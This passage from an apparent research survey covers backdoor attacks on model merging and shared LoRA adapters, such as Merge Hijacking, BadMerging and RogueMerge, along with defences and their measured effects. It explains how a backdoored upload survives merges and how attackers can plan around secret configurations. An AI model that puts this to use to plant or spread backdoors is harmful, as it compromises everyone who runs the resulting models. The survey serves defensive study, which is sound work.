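An upload with a 1% chance of being included in each of the 160 merges of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an 80% probability of getting into at least one. With a 0.1% chance per merge, the probability is 15%. Real choices are not independent, because people who merge models read the same leaderboards and copy each other's ingredients. Inclusion is therefore more uneven than the formula suggests, with most uploads getting into no merges and a few getting into many.

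Even a backdoor that works perfectly in a merge may reach few users, because some merges are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face showed between 13 and about 1,240 downloads each for four of suayptalha's merges in *Merge Models*.

### Merges of merges

Some models have few direct users but many descendants. MergeFuel is a Hugging Face account whose models exist only for other people to merge or train further. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants' downloads add up to more than the model's own. Merged language models had 30% more influence by this measure than their unmerged siblings, though merging may not be the cause. An attacker could reach more users through one popular merge than through many direct downloads.

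MythoMist 7B, for example, includes Toppy M 7B, which is itself a merge made with task arithmetic. Both models list Zephyr 7B beta as an ingredient, so MythoMist contains Zephyr's task vector twice, once directly and once through Toppy M. A backdoor in Zephyr would also have been included twice. Mergekit makes such chains easy to build because one recipe file can feed the result of one merge into the next.

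Without this kind of repetition, a backdoor weakens with every generation. If each generation is an equal merge of two models, the original upload's coefficient is 0.5 in the first, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. The third is below the 0.2 at which Merge Hijacking still did well.

Most family trees are too shallow for this to matter. Horwitz and colleagues found 55% of language models one step from the root of their tree and just over 5% at least five steps away. Laufer and colleagues, however, found a number of models nearly 40 generations down. They expect that if merging becomes more popular, almost all the models on the site could end up in one connected family.

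Long chains are also difficult to trace. A recipe lists the models that went into one merge, but not the models that went into those. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, uploaders or the site had deleted 1,612, or nearly 5%, so a merger may be unable to inspect every ancestor of a popular merge.

### Shared adapters

People also share LoRA adapters, which store the changes from fine-tuning in a small file that users load on top of the base model. Horwitz and colleagues say these adapters are now the usual way to fine-tune generative models such as Llama 3.

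Much of the attacker's uncertainty disappears when a user loads a single adapter at full strength. The user then applies the attacker's task vector with a coefficient of 1 and no partners, so an ordinary backdoor works as it did on the attacker's machine. The uncertainty returns only when the user combines several adapters or changes an adapter's strength.

In LoRATK, a 2024 attack on shared adapters, the attacker does the merging. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only a backdoor, merges it with useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads the combinations. The attacker therefore knows the partners, coefficients and algorithm, and can check each result before publishing it, but must still get people to download the adapter. Malicious adapters may not spread far beyond their direct users, since Laufer and colleagues found adapters far less likely than full fine-tunes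 to have descendants.

### Tests with real models and the question of real incidents

Merge Hijacking's tests with downloaded partners, in which the backdoor worked 77% to 97% of the time, are close to a real community merge. They used one or two partners, which is closer to community practice than the six- and eight-model merges in *BadMerging*. But Yuan and colleagues chose the partners and put their own model into the merge. The tests therefore show that a backdoor can survive merging with strangers' models, but not whether a stranger would have picked the malicious model.

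It is unknown whether a malicious upload has ever ended up in a merged model outside research. *RogueMerge* (Zhang et al.) describes the origin of third-party models as largely unverified, but its example, the Japanese mathematics merge, involved no malicious model. The example shows that people choose strangers' models for their skills, which is a precondition for an attack, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

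The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. A backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the trigger, and because most uploaders don't declare their models' parents, a discovered backdoor would be hard to trace to the upload it came from. Attackers also may not have bothered, since many merges have few users and someone who can build a popular backdoored model could wait for people to run it directly.

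### Merging inside a company

Companies also merge models, often only their own. The in-the-wild study notes that organisations accumulate dozens of checkpoints fine-tuned for different purposes, which merging could put to use. If a company trained every model in the merge itself, an attacker can't get a backdoored model into it by uploading one. They would have to tamper with the training data of one of the checkpoints, or work for the company.

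An employee could know the whole merging configuration and might even choose it. An outsider who only poisoned some training data would know much less than the uploader of a public model, because the company publishes no recipes and may merge differently from hobbyists. If the merge averages several checkpoints trained for the same task, the partners would also be the kind that weakened BadMerging most.

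Many companies probably fall between the two cases and merge an outside specialist model with their own checkpoints. Such a merge is vulnerable to a malicious upload, but its recipe stays private, so the uploader can't learn from it or find out whether the attack worked.

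## What the merger's own choices can do

Merging is a partial defence even if the merger doesn't suspect a backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged backdoored text classifiers with other models for the same task. This removed most of the backdoors with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What averaging removes for free

The main tests used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive. Arora and colleagues planted five well-known backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model. They averaged each copy with one clean model, then averaged all five copies with the clean model.

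| Backdoor | Success before merging, % | Averaged with one clean model, % | Average of all six models, % | Clean model alone, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 100 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column isn't zero because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. The six-model average comes close to that error rate, although five of the six models have backdoors. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.9%, slightly above the backdoored models' mean of 92.4%.

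One clean partner is often too few to disable a backdoor. When the only partner was a clean model trained on a different collection of film reviews, BadNet still worked 99.5% of the time. With three clean partners, each trained on a different collection of reviews, it worked 13.1% of the time, and accuracy fell by about one point. The length of training also matters. In a two-model merge, a backdoor succeeded 67.3% of the time when the backdoored model had trained for three times as long as the clean one.

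Averaging also worked against a backdoor in text generation. A language model from a competition on finding backdoors produced the attacker's text for 98.5% of triggered prompts. Averaging it with a single clean model cut the rate to 2%. Many hobbyist merges use a coefficient of about 0.5, so they may already stop some ordinary backdoors, though the film-review results suggest that others would survive.

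The defence preserves the model's skill only because the partners do the same task. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a merger who wants to clean a sentiment classifier needs other sentiment classifiers. If the uploaded model is the only source of a skill, averaging dilutes that skill along with the backdoor.

The attacks were also designed for victims who would run the model unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues built BadMerging to work whether the coefficient is large or small, so dilution alone is much less of a threat to it.

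### More partners and smaller coefficients

Pawlak and colleagues directly tested averaging against stronger attacks. They merged one backdoored image classifier with five or nine clean ones for the same task, and strengthened BadNets and BadMerging. Each cell gives the success rate for CIFAR100, then for ImageNet100.

| Attack | Six models, coefficient 0.2, % | Ten models, coefficient 0.1, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
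| BadNets | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 100 / 100 | 12.2 / 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 34.9 / 97.0 | 27.3 / 84.0 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 100 / 100 | 97.2 / 99.99 |

The first row matches the finding of Arora and colleagues. The second is the best case for the merger, because adding four clean models made an attack that had always worked usually fail. The larger clean merges were also slightly more accurate (89.7% compared with 89.4% on CIFAR100). But the last row shows that an attacker can prepare a backdoor well enough for it to survive a coefficient of 0.1 and nine partners that give the right answers.

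When the models do different tasks, lowering one upload's coefficient weakens that upload's skill, and lowering all of them moves the merge back towards the base model. The merger also doesn't know which upload to weaken. When Zhang and colleagues raised only the honest partners' coefficients, RogueMerge's backdoor lost about 14 points, but the merged model's utility (its average score as a percentage of the base model's) fell from 132% to 128%. A real merger would probably raise the attacker's coefficient too, so even this modest gain against the backdoor is optimistic.

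A small coefficient also gives little protection against a trigger that already fools the base model. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers did not weaken as the merge included more clean models for different tasks.

### An unusual or random algorithm

The choice of algorithm made little difference to ordinary backdoors. On film reviews, their average success rate was 23.1% with simple averaging, 22.8% with TIES and 23.5% with Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model.

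Switching to DELLA is the most useful change of algorithm against RogueMerge, although it weakened only jailbreaking and not the backdoor. The switch doesn't seem to reduce utility, which was 127% for benign merges with DELLA and 123% for those with task arithmetic.

A merger could also pick one of the six tested algorithms at random. Jailbreaking success on familiar prompts would then average about 80%, compared with 54% for always using DELLA. Against a finished upload, a random choice can never beat the best fixed one. The case for randomising is that attackers would start training for DELLA if everyone used it.

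Merging algorithms that haven't been tested against any attack, such as layer stacking, might resist backdoors better or worse than those that have. A merger who chose one would have no evidence either way, and would have to check separately whether the merged model performs well.

### A limit on the size of updates

Federated learning systems often limit the length of each participant's update, a defence called norm clipping. A merger can do the same to task vectors. With a limit $C$, each vector becomes

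$$\tau_i' = \tau_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \tau_i \rVert}\Big)$$

Clipping shrinks any task vector longer than $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction, and leaves shorter ones unchanged. If a task vector has length 2 and $C$ is 0.5, a coefficient of 0.3 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.075 without clipping. Clipping is therefore another way to reduce the coefficient for the largest updates.

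Zhang and colleagues tried three limits on task-arithmetic merges. Each cell gives RogueMerge's success rate over all attack prompts, with the merged model's utility in brackets. The last row, calculated from their results for honest merges, shows how often the same prompts succeed without an attacker.

| Limit | Backdoor, % | Jailbreaking, % | Prompt extraction, % | Prompt injection, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
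| None | 99.3 (132) | 69.8 (128) | 78 (129) | 49 (133) |
| 1.5 | 80 (130) | 46.5 (117) | 67.7 (126) | 45.3 (128) |
| 1.0 | 40.5 (123) | 40.3 (115) | 68.3 (126) | 44 (128) |
| 0.5 | 0 (112) | 29.5 (114) | 66 (112) | 36.7 (121) |
| Honest merge, no limit | 0 (123) | 14.5 (123) | 7 (123) | 33.7 (123) |

The strictest clipping limit removes the backdoor completely. It also removes nearly all of the attack's effect on prompt injection, which falls to within three points of the honest merge. Most of the 49% was there without an attacker, although Zhang and colleagues describe prompt injection as largely unaffected by clipping. Only prompt extraction resists clipping.

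They call the loss of utility prohibitive. The strictest limit lowers the backdoored merge's 132% score by 20 points. An honest merge scores 123%, however, so a merger who expected that score would see a loss of 11 points, about half of what merging had gained over the base model. At the middle limit, the backdoored merge scores the same as an honest one and the backdoor works 40.5% of the time. That looks like a reasonable tradeoff for a merger who can tolerate some risk.

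A figure for how clipping affects an honest merge is missing. Most merges probably contain no attacker, but a merger who clips as a precaution accepts any loss in performance every time. If an honest merge also lost 20 points under the strictest limit, it would score 103%, and there would be little reason to merge.

Clipping would probably work less well against BadMerging, since it moves the merge towards the base model, where BadMerging's trigger is effective by itself.

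### Training the uploads before merging

A merger can also fine-tune a downloaded model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. This lowered RogueMerge's backdoor success by only one point, and training for longer didn't help. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the training directly discourages the hidden behaviour. Utility stayed at 132%, so the main burden is the data and computing time.

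Distillation, which trains the downloaded model to imitate another model, did better. Using a smaller instruction-following version of Llama as the model to imitate, Zhang and colleagues report that distillation reduced backdoor success to 59.8% and utility only to 130%. It had less effect on jailbreaking (65.5%) and prompt extraction (74%).

Zhang and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes the weights most involved in an attack. Prompt extraction fell from 78% to 37.3% with almost no loss of utility. They describe the reductions from pruning as slight, which fits jailbreaking (63%) but not prompt extraction, which fell by more than half. However, the merger needs examples of the attack to choose which weights to remove, and so has to know what to look for.

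In these tests, the defender treated the attacker's model. Real mergers don't know which model that is, so they would have to treat every downloaded model. Distilling four models takes four training runs and a trustworthy teacher for each skill, which removes much of the appeal of merging. Combining distillation with a mild update limit might be worth trying, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of the combination.

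### Subtracting a known backdoor

If adding a task vector can add a backdoor, subtracting a similar vector might remove it. Pawlak and colleagues turn this idea into a defence that doesn't require the merger to know the attacker's trigger, target or data. The merger trains two models on any convenient dataset, one clean and one with a simple backdoor of the merger's own. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector $b$, and the merger subtracts a multiple of it:

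$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda_d\, b$$

This helps only if the known backdoor overlaps with the unknown one. There is some reason to expect overlap, because backdoor vectors from separate BadMerging attacks had average cosine similarities of 0.60 on CIFAR100 and 0.72 on ImageNet100, higher than those of ordinary task vectors for the same task. However, the merger's backdoor uses a different kind of trigger, so the overlap could be smaller.

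The tests used the same ten-model, same-task merges as before. With $\lambda_d = 0.5$, BadMerging's success fell from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. That is a good result for very little work, but the attack still succeeds about half the time on ImageNet100.

The strengthened attack was harder to remove. At $\lambda_d = 0.3$, subtraction lowered its success only from 97.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR100 and hardly changed it on ImageNet100. A larger subtraction reportedly lowered success to 64.9% on CIFAR100, but the results for that setting, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for a weaker version of the attack, so one set may be a copying error.

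Subtraction did much worse in merges of different tasks. *From Parameters to Feature Space* tested it on six-task merges, where it reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.4% to 64.2% and average accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. The backdoor vector evidently overlaps with weights that the benign tasks depend on. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline, not a final solution.

### Correcting in feature space

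*From Parameters to Feature Space* (June 2026) proposes a more elaborate defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which also doesn't require knowing the trigger. It analyses a model's features, the numbers that represent a picture inside the network, rather than searching the weights for the backdoor.

The defender starts with 10,000 ordinary labelled images that need not come from any of the merged tasks. LFPM searches for a disturbance that changes the merged model's features in the way a backdoor would. The disturbance should move many different pictures towards the same place but leave the features that identify each picture's contents alone. The defender then trains an additional model to classify the disturbed pictures correctly and blends its task vector $\tau_d$ into the merge:

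$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_d$$

The training relies on cross-task linearity, which means that when two models come from the same base, blending their weights gives roughly the same features as blending their features directly. LFPM can therefore train the additional model to correct a range of blends without building each one.

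The tests compared LFPM with subtraction and with PAM, an existing defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. BadMerging and LoBAM both attacked car recognition, a partner's task.

| Defence | BadMerging's success, % | Average accuracy, % | LoBAM's success, % | Average accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| Subtraction | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
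| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 |

These are the strongest results of any defence tested here against BadMerging. LFPM also reduced attack success from 99.96% to 2.4% when the attack was designed with knowledge of how LFPM works. Its advantage over PAM is mostly in accuracy, and the two are close against LoBAM.

The accuracy loss differed between tasks, which the average does not show. With BadMerging, LFPM left accuracy on CIFAR100 unchanged, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. Part of the loss may come from the factor $1-\alpha$, which shrinks every honest contribution along with the attacker's. A merger who needs the traffic-sign skill might not accept this trade-off.

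The experiments, like those on subtraction, cover only image classifiers. Language models have no short list of labels against which to correct a disturbed input, so it isn't obvious that either defence would stop RogueMerge.

### Is it worth keeping the configuration secret?

The merger loses nothing when an attacker is uncertain, and can increase that uncertainty by hiding the configuration or choosing it at random. How much this helps depends on what the attacker has prepared for.

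In the toy merge, the uploader's change multiplied by the coefficient had to exceed 0.5. An attacker who guesses a coefficient of 0.3 therefore makes a change of just over 1.67. A more careful attacker prepares for any coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4 and makes a change of just over 2.5.

| Merger's coefficient | Success of the attacker who guessed 0.3 | Success of the prepared attacker | Average share of each honest task vector |
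| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 or 0.4, by coin toss | 50% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Always 0.2, kept secret | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |

The coin toss halves the guesser's success without changing the average share of the honest skills. Always using 0.2 reduces it further but weakens every skill, and it stops working once attackers learn the habit, perhaps from recipes the merger has published. The coin toss has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the rule can prepare a change for 0.2 that also works at 0.4.

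Neither choice stops the prepared attacker. An attack that works under every configuration in a set also works under any random choice from that set, so the merger can gain protection only by using configurations outside the set.

Secrecy could still force the attacker to upload a less useful model. In the toy, the larger change lowers the uploaded model's usefulness by 25 points instead of 17, so fewer people might choose it. But RogueMerge shows no such loss. Zhang and colleagues report that the backdoored upload scored 232% of the base model's result on its own task, compared with 226% for an honest upload. Its backdoor also worked with all six algorithms and across the tested range of coefficients, so a merger who randomises among those options gains almost nothing.

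Hiding the partners' identities helps even less against BadMerging, which lost less than two percentage points when the attacker didn't know them. The largest measured effect of a wrong guess was a 65-point drop on CIFAR100, when BadMerging was used with partners trained for its own task. That protection came from the partners, and the strengthened attack overcame it.

The merger can choose a configuration outside the attacker's set, such as a coefficient of 0.05 or a very strict update limit. Such configurations are rare mainly because they make poor merges. Keeping a configuration secret helps most when it is both useful and unexpected, but attackers have an incentive to prepare for it once it becomes popular.

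A company can keep its recipe private without much harm to others, but a hobbyist who publishes a merge without its recipe makes it harder for anyone who later merges that model to find out whether a known bad model is among its ancestors.

A merger can also lose the benefit of random merging by selecting among the results. Merging takes little compute, so a merger might build twenty random merges and keep the one with the highest benchmark score. As with evolutionary search, this selection could favour configurations in which the attack works well.
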